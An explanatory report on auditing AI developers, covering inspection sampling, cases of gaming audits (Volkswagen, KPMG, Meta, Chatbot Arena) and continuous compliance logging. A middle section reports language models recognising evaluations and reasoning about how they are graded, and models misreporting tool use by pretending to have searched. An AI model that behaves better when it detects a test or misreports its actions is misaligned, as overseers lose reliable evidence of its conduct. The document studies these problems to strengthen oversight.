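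Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds it in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that reviews its work, but notes that researchers have debated whether the paradox holds in games that are repeated or have many players. A designer can avoid the question by fixing the inspection rate in the contract or the law, so that the auditor can't inspect less often after a run of clean results.

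A detection probability too low to find violations reliably can still deter them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In an illustrative case, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to notice in time. If the other country does notice in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes unnoticed and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, is enough to deter it. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Under Gan's formula, cutting that figure to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring.

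The required frequency can also change over time. Computing power continues to grow during Gan's pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. The time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and the monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles.

The game assumes a single decision-maker who knows the odds of detection and weighs them calmly. But an engineer who forgets to run a test hasn't considered the fine, and a manager facing a launch deadline may not know the inspection rate. Auditors need a high probability of detecting such mistakes, however large the penalty.

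### When the assumptions fail

Randomly drawn inspections can still fail to be random in practice if the people inspected can recognise and avoid them. Avenhaus describes ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the inspection rate roughly matched the game's solution. In 1997 the city treasurer nevertheless complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who recognised the inspectors and avoided them. An AI developer could similarly recognise an audit from a meeting request or a new account on its systems.

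The auditor should also draw the sample after the developer has finalised the list. The IAEA does this at some fuel plants with short-notice random inspections. The operator continually submits data about its operations to a "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors will come to check them. In the running example, the developer would submit each test result when the change went live, and the auditor would later choose which changes to examine. Checking every fifth change would be easier to organise but as predictable as a fixed visiting date.

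The formulas apply only to the items on the list, not to changes that nobody logged. Violations are probably more likely than other changes to be missing from the list, since someone who skips the safety check may have bypassed the release software too. The auditor therefore needs to test separately whether the list is complete before applying any of these percentages to the developer's conduct as a whole.

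Finally, the auditor may inspect a violation and not recognise it. The IAEA glossary separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying the defect, and detection requires both. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations in a sample, finding one at a 1% violation rate takes 598 items instead of 299. Poor recognition can also make deterrence impossible. For a $1 million fine to deter a violation that gains $10 million, the chance of detection must be 91%, which an auditor who recognises 80% of violations cannot reach even by inspecting every item.

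Repeating an audit helps less than it appears to if the auditor makes the same mistake each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 data-protection controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of discovering a given deficient control in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. The three-year figure assumes that the auditor has an independent chance of recognising the deficiency at each inspection. If the auditor's method instead always misses the same fifth of deficiencies and always reveals the rest, the three-year figure falls to 63%, and further audits cannot raise it above 80%.

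Nuclear inspectors use several tests of different precision because a test can fail to recognize a defective item. Geist distinguishes items that are missing all or most of their material, a substantial part of it, or a tiny fraction. A simple radiation check reveals an empty container, but detecting a tiny shortfall requires laboratory analysis. In one of his examples, with 200 items and a 50% detection target, inspectors make six simple checks, three finer measurements and one laboratory analysis. They need few precise measurements because someone who takes only a little material from each item has to tamper with many items.

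An auditor of the assistant could likewise check that each of many changes has a test result, compare the tested and released versions for fewer, and rerun the test for a handful. But the nuclear sample sizes don't carry over directly, because it takes many small thefts of uranium to make a bomb, whereas one slightly weakened safety test could let a dangerous model through.

Tests can also flag a violation when the developer has complied. Avenhaus shows that these false alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating, because a developer that expects to be accused even when it complies has less to lose by cheating.

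### Random and risk-based selection

Auditors often prefer risk-based selection, in which they choose items that are more likely to violate the rule or would do more harm if they did. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes are high-risk, such as new models and new tools, and 950 are routine. The auditor can examine 60 changes and wants to catch either a single violation among the high-risk changes or ten among the routine ones.

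| Selection of 60 changes | Chance of catching one high-risk violation | Chance of catching at least one of ten routine violations |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 6% | 46% |
| All 50 high-risk changes and 10 random routine ones | 100% | 10% |
| 30 high-risk and 30 routine changes, each group drawn at random | 60% | 28% |

If a high-risk violation would do much more damage than a routine one, checking all 50 high-risk changes is the best use of the auditor's time. But the auditor then learns little about the routine changes, and can't apply the rule of three to the whole list as if the 60 checked changes were a simple random sample. A developer that knows the plan can also move its violations to the routine group, and would run no risk of detection there if the auditor dropped the ten routine checks.

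Grouping items and sampling at random within each group keeps some of both advantages. At the uranium plant, the IAEA manual's formula selects about 4% of the 20 kg items but 1% of the 5 kg items, because a diverter would have to empty more of the smaller ones. The manual tests three ways of spreading the 1,500 kg loss over different groups, and the overall chance of missing it stays between 4.3% and 4.9%, so the diverter gains no advantage by splitting the theft. Avenhaus reports a related result from arms control, that inspectors should put more effort where violators have more to gain, and that violations are also concentrated there.

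The auditor should decide which group each change belongs in. If the developer decides, it can describe a new tool as a routine update and cut the tool's chance of inspection from 100% to about 1%.

A regulator that oversees several developers must also divide its effort among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses how an inspector should divide imperfect inspections between two parties. If each extra day of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should spread the days over both parties. If each extra day adds more than the last, for instance because a team needs weeks to understand a developer's systems before it can find anything, the inspector should choose one party at random and spend all the days there.

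## How developers and models behave differently under inspection

Sample-size formulas assume that the items an auditor examines are like the rest. This assumption fails if the developer knows when the auditor is coming, knows which items or tests the auditor will use, or gives the auditor a different system from the one its customers use. Local governments, an accounting firm and a carmaker have each exploited one of these weaknesses. AI adds another problem, because a model may recognise a test even if nobody at the developer intended it to.

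### Knowing the date

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether each county meets national limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. To save money, many monitoring sites run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the calendar before the year begins. A county that exceeds the limits faces tighter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways, so local officials especially want clean air on monitoring days.

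Using satellite readings from 2001 to 2013, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that the air near 1,193 monitoring sites held 1.6% more particles on days when the monitors were off. There was no such gap near sites that ran every day. When sites that ran one day in six closed, the gap near them disappeared, because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days, and the official readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was.

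A gap of 1.6% is small, about the usual difference between a weekday and a weekend. But it exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it vanished when they had been far below, so the readings were less reliable for the counties at greatest risk of failing. City governments contributed to some of the gap by issuing public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a warning was 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, but this adds only about 100 warnings to the 6,232 in the data, so most of the gap probably has other causes.

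An AI developer with a fixed audit date could likewise take extra care before each visit, especially after a bad result. One remedy is to visit more often. Sites that ran every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou still found some response at sites far from any daily monitor. More frequent sampling costs more, however. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it ran every sixth day and $41,000 if it ran daily. A secret random schedule, an approach supported by the inspection games, needs no extra visits. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because random days would have been more expensive to administer.

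Hospital staff know about an unannounced inspection once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, makes unannounced visits called surveys. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks.

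The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, Barnett and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Patients probably did better while inspectors were in the building, but the number of admissions and the length of stay did not change significantly, so the data don't show what the staff did differently.

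Staff can't prepare for an unannounced inspection, but the day of the visit still isn't typical. Barnett and colleagues could measure the change only because hospitals also record deaths in weeks without an inspection. An auditor who arrives unannounced at an AI developer should likewise begin by copying the records of the preceding weeks, because what staff do during the visit is better evidence of what they can do than of what they normally do.

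### Knowing the sample

KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, audits public companies, and the PCAOB, a US oversight board, inspects a selection of those audits each year. The board keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. KPMG made better results a priority and hired a PCAOB official, who brought the confidential list of that year's inspections with him. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an SEC settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes what followed.

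In March 2016 a board inspector, angry about a missed promotion, read a former colleague now at KPMG the names of 13 clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had already published its opinions on these companies, but professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Senior staff used the remaining weeks to review the papers for seven banks on the list and proposed revisions to the audit teams. They told colleagues the review was routine and covered 35 bank audits.

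That year the PCAOB did not criticize KPMG's audits of banks' general reserves for bad loans, an area where it had often found fault, and it marked two of the audits it reviewed as examples of high quality. After KPMG reported the leak, the board inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six of them. The two groups were small and not randomly chosen, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of the leak's effect, but it is large enough to show that the first results were weak evidence about KPMG's other bank audits. KPMG paid $50 million to settle this matter and a separate one over cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

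The previous year's leak had done less damage. By the time KPMG's managers saw the 2015 list, the firm had locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone had changed any papers. KPMG could still coach its staff on the questions inspectors were likely to ask. The firm has since begun locking electronic papers within two business days.

Locking the assistant's test records as each change goes live would give an auditor the same protection that the IAEA's mailbox provides. If the auditor also draws the 60 changes on the spot, using a random number nobody knew beforehand, there is no list to leak. Risk-based selection is harder to protect because someone has to plan it. KPMG also passed the board's confidential selection criteria to a consultant whose job was to predict which audits the board would pick. An AI developer that knows its auditor always examines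 new models and new tools can make the same kind of prediction without a leak, which is a reason to keep some of the sample random.

### Knowing the test

Anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in Meta's public database, the Ad Library. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements (full text in Carrier Management, 2025). According to the documents, Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using searches of the library as a simple test of how well the company was dealing with scams. Japan was then considering whether to make Meta verify the identity of all advertisers, which would have cost the company revenue.

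Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find fraudulent advertisements. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 such advertisements, and none in the final four days. One document described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta then built keyword lists for other countries and added the method to a global plan for dealing with regulators. Japan did not introduce the verification rule, but Reuters did not establish that the cleaner searches were the reason.

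Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the practice was not misleading. He said that the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as the library, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year.

The deletions removed real scams, as Stone says, but they also stopped the searches from working as a sample. If staff delete every fraudulent advertisement that appears in searches for a known list of words, a regulator who searches for those words will find none, however many remain under other words. The same would happen if the assistant's developer learned the auditor's list of harmful requests and made the assistant refuse only those. Each refusal would be a real improvement, but a perfect score would provide almost no evidence of how the assistant responds to similar requests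 in other words.

The regulators could have protected themselves by drawing advertisements at random from the whole database, or by changing their search terms and keeping them private. But new terms make it harder to compare results from year to year, because a different score may only reflect a harder list. An auditor can limit this problem by mixing old and new questions and reporting their scores separately.

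### Showing the auditor a different system

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists what the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These matched the official test procedure, so the test was easier to recognise when an inspector followed the procedure more exactly.

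Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, whose 2014 analysis raised questions about the cars' emissions in actual use. A week after the EPA announced the violation in September 2015, it told manufacturers in a letter that it would add tests to look for such devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reprints the letter.

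Even without a hidden switch, an AI developer can be judged on an unrepresentative system by testing several versions and choosing which result to show. Chatbot Arena is a website, now run by LMArena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model, and companies advertise high ranks. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had privately tested many versions there before publishing a single score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

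Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error, and the highest score usually belongs to a version that was lucky. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

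LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical models lay within each other's margins of error. They did, but that is also why picking the higher score is misleading. LMArena has a better argument about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points, but the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. LMArena's analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive after release. LMArena also said that any company may test privately, and that it would label scores provisional if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

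A safety test usually lacks this correction, because nobody keeps voting after the release. Suppose a borderline version of the assistant passes the safety check one time in five. A developer that runs the check ten times and reports only the best result has an 89% chance of getting a pass to show the auditor. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and allow no withdrawals. An auditor can similarly ask for a complete list of test runs, including the failures, but has to rely on the developer to supply it.

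Llama 4 also showed how an evaluated model can differ from the released one. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters (The Decoder, 2025). Its answers were longer than the public model's and had more formatting and emoticons. Meta called the version "experimental", so this was much more open than Volkswagen's software, but a reader who saw the score beside the public model's name could easily have assumed that the public model had earned it.

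### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised a test, but a language model can learn to recognise one from its training, since tests tend to look different from ordinary requests. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It matters to an auditor if the model then behaves differently, and OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

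*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 answering ordinary users and taking standard tests. They gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the reasoning the model had written before answering for statements that this was a test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its work would be checked or graded. The table includes a third group of transcripts, from tests the researchers built out of real conversations.

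| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Standard tests | Real use | Tests built from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| The model's reasoning stated that its alignment was being tested | 26.8% in tests for scheming; 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks; none in tests of ability | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned how its work would be checked | 0.84% to 76%, depending on the test | 0.12% | 0.076% |

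The top row measures whether the model can tell a test from real use when asked, which is easier than noticing unprompted during a task. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the model's mistakes about real use were understandable because people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Models seem to have become more aware of being tested as they improved. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls that an early model mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. OpenAI's later model o3 did so much more often, and some of the training meant to improve its alignment at least doubled the rate.

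When a model can recognise tests, its test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. If an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no violations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, provided the model behaves in use as it does in tests. But if the model recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only three tests measure its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises to 63%. If it recognises only the 27% of tests in which its reasoning mentions being tested, about 220 informative tests remain and the limit is about 1.4%.

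The 63% is a worst case, not an estimate, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. Auditors can't observe recognition that the model doesn't mention, so the evidence is compatible with both limits. They can at least measure awareness for each set of tests and report it beside the result. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests where it mentioned being tested with its behaviour in the others. If the model does markedly better when it mentions a test, the overall score is probably too favourable. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because tests the model recognised silently are grouped with those it didn't recognise.

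### Tests built from real usage

An auditor can test a model on conversations that people really had, instead of trying to disguise an invented test. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They select messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the unreleased new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about which tools the model used. The share of bad answers is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released, and the researchers check it by repeating the measurement on real traffic after the release.

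Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions of how often prohibited content would appear before looking at the real rates. Among the kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of 13. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. As the table shows, GPT-5.2 was no more likely to think it was being tested in simulated conversations than in real ones.

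The forecasts did less well when compared with the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on the main statistical measure. It improved on the simple assumption mostly where behaviour changed a lot, which is where a forecast is most useful. Even there, it could be badly wrong. Some models had begun to use their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

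Copying the product in a test is hardest for agents, which edit files and call other software. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so another model has to simulate the responses. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past responses from similar tools and read-only access to the network. A third model then tried to pick the real session out of a pair. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 11.6% without the extra material. An outside auditor would need unusually deep access to build a similar simulation.

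The method also raises a privacy concern because it reuses what people typed for another purpose. OpenAI took conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only overall rates. It left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends through its API. These exclusions protect people but leave gaps in the test. If the assistant misbehaves mainly when a business connects it to company documents, the forecast will miss that misbehavior. Automatic removal may also overlook some identifying details, so an auditor should avoid taking copies of the conversations away. The auditor could instead choose the random sample and the grading instructions and let the developer run the test, but would then depend on the developer's software.

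Outsiders can do a weaker version without private data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. Williams and colleagues made estimates from 100,000 of these conversations that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with recent private conversations. They also used the WildChat conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave more, and were right 63.9% of the time. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and that AI use has changed since the conversations were collected.

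Real conversations are a poor way to look for rare disasters. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000, so a dangerous answer that occurs once in a million uses could easily go undetected. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks. An auditor of the assistant would want real conversations to estimate how often ordinary failures occur, and deliberate requests for help with weapons to find out whether the worst failure is possible, although the model can more easily recognise those requests as tests.

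### Keeping the developer from watching the test

When an auditor tests a model through an API, every question passes through the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues note that companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena through their own API can collect all the prompts that users send to those models. To measure how much this data helps, they trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data. The copy whose training data was 70% Arena conversations won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, while one trained without them won 23.5%. The Arena conversations did little to improve results on other tasks.

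LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that anyone would rise as far on the live leaderboard. The fixed set is more relevant to an auditor because most safety tests are also fixed sets. A developer that has seen last year's questions can do better on them this year without making the assistant safer, and this may happen by accident if the questions end up in its training data.

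The auditor can prevent this by running the model on computers that the developer can't observe. The developer then has to hand over the model's parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. Anyone who steals them from the auditor can run the model without its safeguards. A large model also needs expensive hardware and often help from the engineers who built it. A compromise is a sealed machine on the developer's premises, where the auditor enters the questions and takes away the answers, but the auditor then has to verify that the machine is sealed. In either arrangement, the model may run without the filters and system prompt that customers get, in which case the auditor has tested only part of the product.

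A cheaper option is for the auditor to open several ordinary customer accounts under neutral names and spread its questions over some weeks. This tests the real product, filters included, and gives the developer no particular reason to treat the auditor differently. It comes closest to how the West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen. However, the developer may store the questions, and may suspend an account used to ask many dangerous ones. The auditor also sees only the public product, not the versions the company uses internally. A contract can protect the accounts from suspension, and the product team need not learn which accounts they are if someone else at the developer handles the arrangement.

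### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the same as the one available to the public. An auditor with access to the model's files can check whether the two are the same by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the files changes. The auditor records the hash of the model it tested and later compares it with the hash of the model on the machines that serve customers.

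If the hash of the audited model file matches the hash of the deployed one, this proves that the two files are identical. The match does not cover the system prompt, the filters or the software that decides which model answers which user, so the auditor needs hashes of those as well. Even a harmless update changes the hash, and the developer must then explain what it altered. The larger weakness is that the developer's own machines report the hash of the deployed file, and a dishonest developer could make them report the expected one. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, is meant to prevent this.

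An auditor without access to the files can send the same questions to the tested model and the public product and compare the answers. Because a model's wording varies between attempts, the auditor has to repeat each question and compare how often each kind of answer appears. If the product refuses 70% of a set of borderline requests and the tested model refused 95%, the auditor has good grounds to ask why. The comparison can reveal a difference without explaining it, as Facchini's repeated audits of GPT-4.1 did, and it can't prove that two systems are the same. If 300 randomly chosen questions get matching answers, up to about 1% of similar questions could still get different ones, and a change that affects a single dangerous subject would probably fall within that 1%.

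A match on the day of release may not last, because of configuration drift. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison at random times through the year. The few hundred questions this takes cost little.

### When to give notice

The evidence so far supports unannounced audits, but developers have fair reasons to ask for notice. Spies target the offices and computers where a company keeps its most capable models, so its guards should turn away a stranger who demands immediate access. The engineer who can explain why a filter changed in March may be on holiday. An auditor who arrives during an emergency may find nobody free to answer questions, which wastes a day for both sides.

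Disruption is less of an objection than it seems. Hospitals have more to lose from distracted staff than a software company does, yet they accept unannounced surveys. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the hospital study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that an inspection is "an enormous fire drill". He had thought it might well harm patients, but the death rate went down.

Security is a stronger objection, but the developer can mostly address it by preparing in advance. It can vet a small group of auditors at the start of the year, issue their passes and accounts, and agree on which rooms and systems they may enter. A visit then needs no new permission, and the guards can confirm an auditor's identity by calling a number they already have. The accounts should exist all year so that creating one doesn't reveal the date of a visit. This costs more than a single planned visit, and the developer has to protect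 accounts that are idle most of the time.

The harm from advance notice depends on what the developer can change before the auditor arrives. KPMG's staff needed only a few weeks to improve papers they could still edit, but could not change papers the firm had already locked. An auditor can therefore give two weeks' notice of interviews and of a review of locked records, as long as it doesn't name the items in advance. It should give no notice before copying records that can still be edited, watching staff carry out a safety check, or testing the public product. For the assistant, that could mean one announced week a year for interviews and documents, and several unannounced days on which the auditor picks recent changes and reruns their tests.

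## Producing compliance evidence during ordinary operation

Between visits, an auditor depends on evidence that the developer's own systems produce. Before a log of everything an AI assistant does can serve as evidence, someone has to decide which entries would show that the developer had kept or broken a rule. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out a method for making those decisions and automating the rest. ETSI is one of the EU's three official standards organisations. Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped write the specification, describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first to make it possible to track regulatory requirements for AI continuously and automatically. The method is voluntary, and the AI Act does not require it.

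### From a rule to a measurement

ETSI's method begins with scoping, in which the developer compiles a single list of requirements from the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to one AI system. When requirements conflict, law outranks official standards, which outrank industry practice and company policy.

The next step, operationalization, turns each requirement into something a program can measure. The developer names the quality at stake, such as privacy, and identifies a risk to it. It then writes a requirement that addresses the risk, chooses a metric, justifies any pass mark, and decides how often to measure and how long to keep the results. The developer records all of this in a human-readable file that directly configures the measuring software.

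In the running example, the risk is that an untested change makes the assistant less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A suitable metric is the number of changes that went live without first passing the safety check, and the threshold is zero. If a change went live at 14:05 and passed the check at 16:30, the software still flags it.

Once the developer has set up the software, it collects evidence, compares the measurements with the thresholds and updates the system's status. A new cycle starts on a schedule, when a new model goes live, or after a warning sign such as a drop in performance. ETSI compares these steps with a traditional audit under ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems:

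| Step | Traditional audit | ETSI's continuous audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The audit team identifies them once for each audit | The developer keeps a standing list |
| Planning | The team sets the audit's scope, assesses risks and assigns work | The developer also chooses metrics and thresholds and configures the software |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents during a set period | Software collects logs, test results and model files |
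| Findings | Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria, often using judgement | Software compares each measurement with its threshold |
| Reporting | Auditors issue a formal report at the end | Software updates the status and issues a report in each cycle |
| Follow-up | Auditors check later whether the fixes worked | The next round of measurement serves as the check |

A traditional auditor can change the plan during an audit, for instance after a strange answer in an interview. With ETSI's method, people make most of the judgements during setup, so a badly chosen threshold produces the same wrong result every week until someone reviews it.

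### ETSI's example of a support assistant

ETSI works through the case of a fictional company, ACME, whose assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The assistant might copy a customer's name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log. Two legal provisions apply, one on data protection by design and one on AI robustness. ACME therefore requires that answers and logs contain no readable personal data.

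The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The scan uses a model that recognises names and a pattern search for email addresses and phone numbers. It covers the production logs and a sample of outputs, and runs weekly and whenever a new version goes live. ACME keeps the evidence for 180 days. The report for July 2025 gives a rate of 0.3%, links to the scan results and lists the assistant as "conformant".

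The threshold permits one leak in 200, although the requirement permits none. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. But false alarms are a better reason to have a person review each detection than to tolerate real leaks. ACME could set one limit for detections, to keep the reviewers' workload manageable, and a limit of zero for confirmed leaks.

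The measured rate also depends on the scanner and the sample. If the scanner misses half of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is over the limit. Even with a perfect scanner, if a random sample of 1,000 outputs contained three leaks, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%, ACME would need to find the same 0.3% in a sample of about 3,700. ETSI requires developers to identify the sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but the example report gives 0.3% without a margin of error.

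In a second example, the assessment fails for a model that forecasts sales for an online retailer. Software compares current sales data with the model's training data every day, using an index that rises as the two diverge. The limit is 0.20. On August 7, 2025, the index stands at 0.27, after three days above the limit. The software changes the status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and issues a plan to retrain the model on recent data by August 15.

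Retraining on recent sales will lower this index almost automatically, because the new training data will resemble current data. A lower index wouldn't prove the forecasts were accurate again, so an auditor should also ask for the forecasting errors before and after the repair.

### Who controls the measurement

ETSI describes three paths, which differ in who judges the results. In self-assessment, the developer reviews its own report and records its own status. In third-party assessment, an outside body reaches its own conclusion from the report and the underlying evidence. In certification, an accredited body audits the report and issues or withdraws a certificate. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the body's software could renew or revoke automatically as new data arrive.

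The developer controls the measurement in all three. It defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics, maintains the software and ensures the necessary files exist. An outside auditor with a live data feed may therefore learn of problems quickly but see only what the developer's software sends. For more independence, the contract could let the auditor select raw outputs at random and run its own scanner on them.

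Many assistants run on a model supplied by another company. ETSI's method lets the assistant's developer automatically retrieve the supplier's conformity status and include it in its own assessment. This avoids repeating work, but the developer also relies on the supplier's choice of metrics and thresholds.

### What a useful record contains

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the AI Act uses the word "traceability" once and never defines it. A draft from the European Committee for Standardization, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, supplies a definition. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor can apply the same test to a single use of the assistant:

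| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session number | 14:05:32, session 8841 | The order of events and which entries belong together |
| Model and configuration version | Model 5, system prompt 31, filter setting 12 | Whether this combination passed the safety check |
| Input and output, or a protected reference to them | A pointer to encrypted text | Whether the answer broke a rule |
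| Filter decision | Risk score 0.74, request allowed | Whether the filter applied its stated threshold |
| Tool actions | Sent an email, with recipient, content and result | What the assistant did besides answering |
| Outside components | Search service, version 9 | Whether a supplier's change affected the answer |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, when, and what they saw | Whether a person authorised a risky step |
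| Overrides and errors | Operator 17 switched off the filter for 20 minutes, with the reason | When a safeguard was not working and who decided that |

Several sources call for parts of this list. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, treats the system's identity, the time, the input reference, the output, the operator and any risk flags as mandatory. It also flags logs that do not identify the system's version. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks whether the log shows which outside AI components, and which versions of them, contributed to an output. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from the software security group OWASP that calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome for actions that affect security.

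ComplianceAtlas also flags systems that log only a sample of events. If a developer logs only a sample, nobody can later look up an incident outside that sample. ACME's scan of sampled outputs doesn't require such limited logging, because a developer can log everything and then measure a sample.

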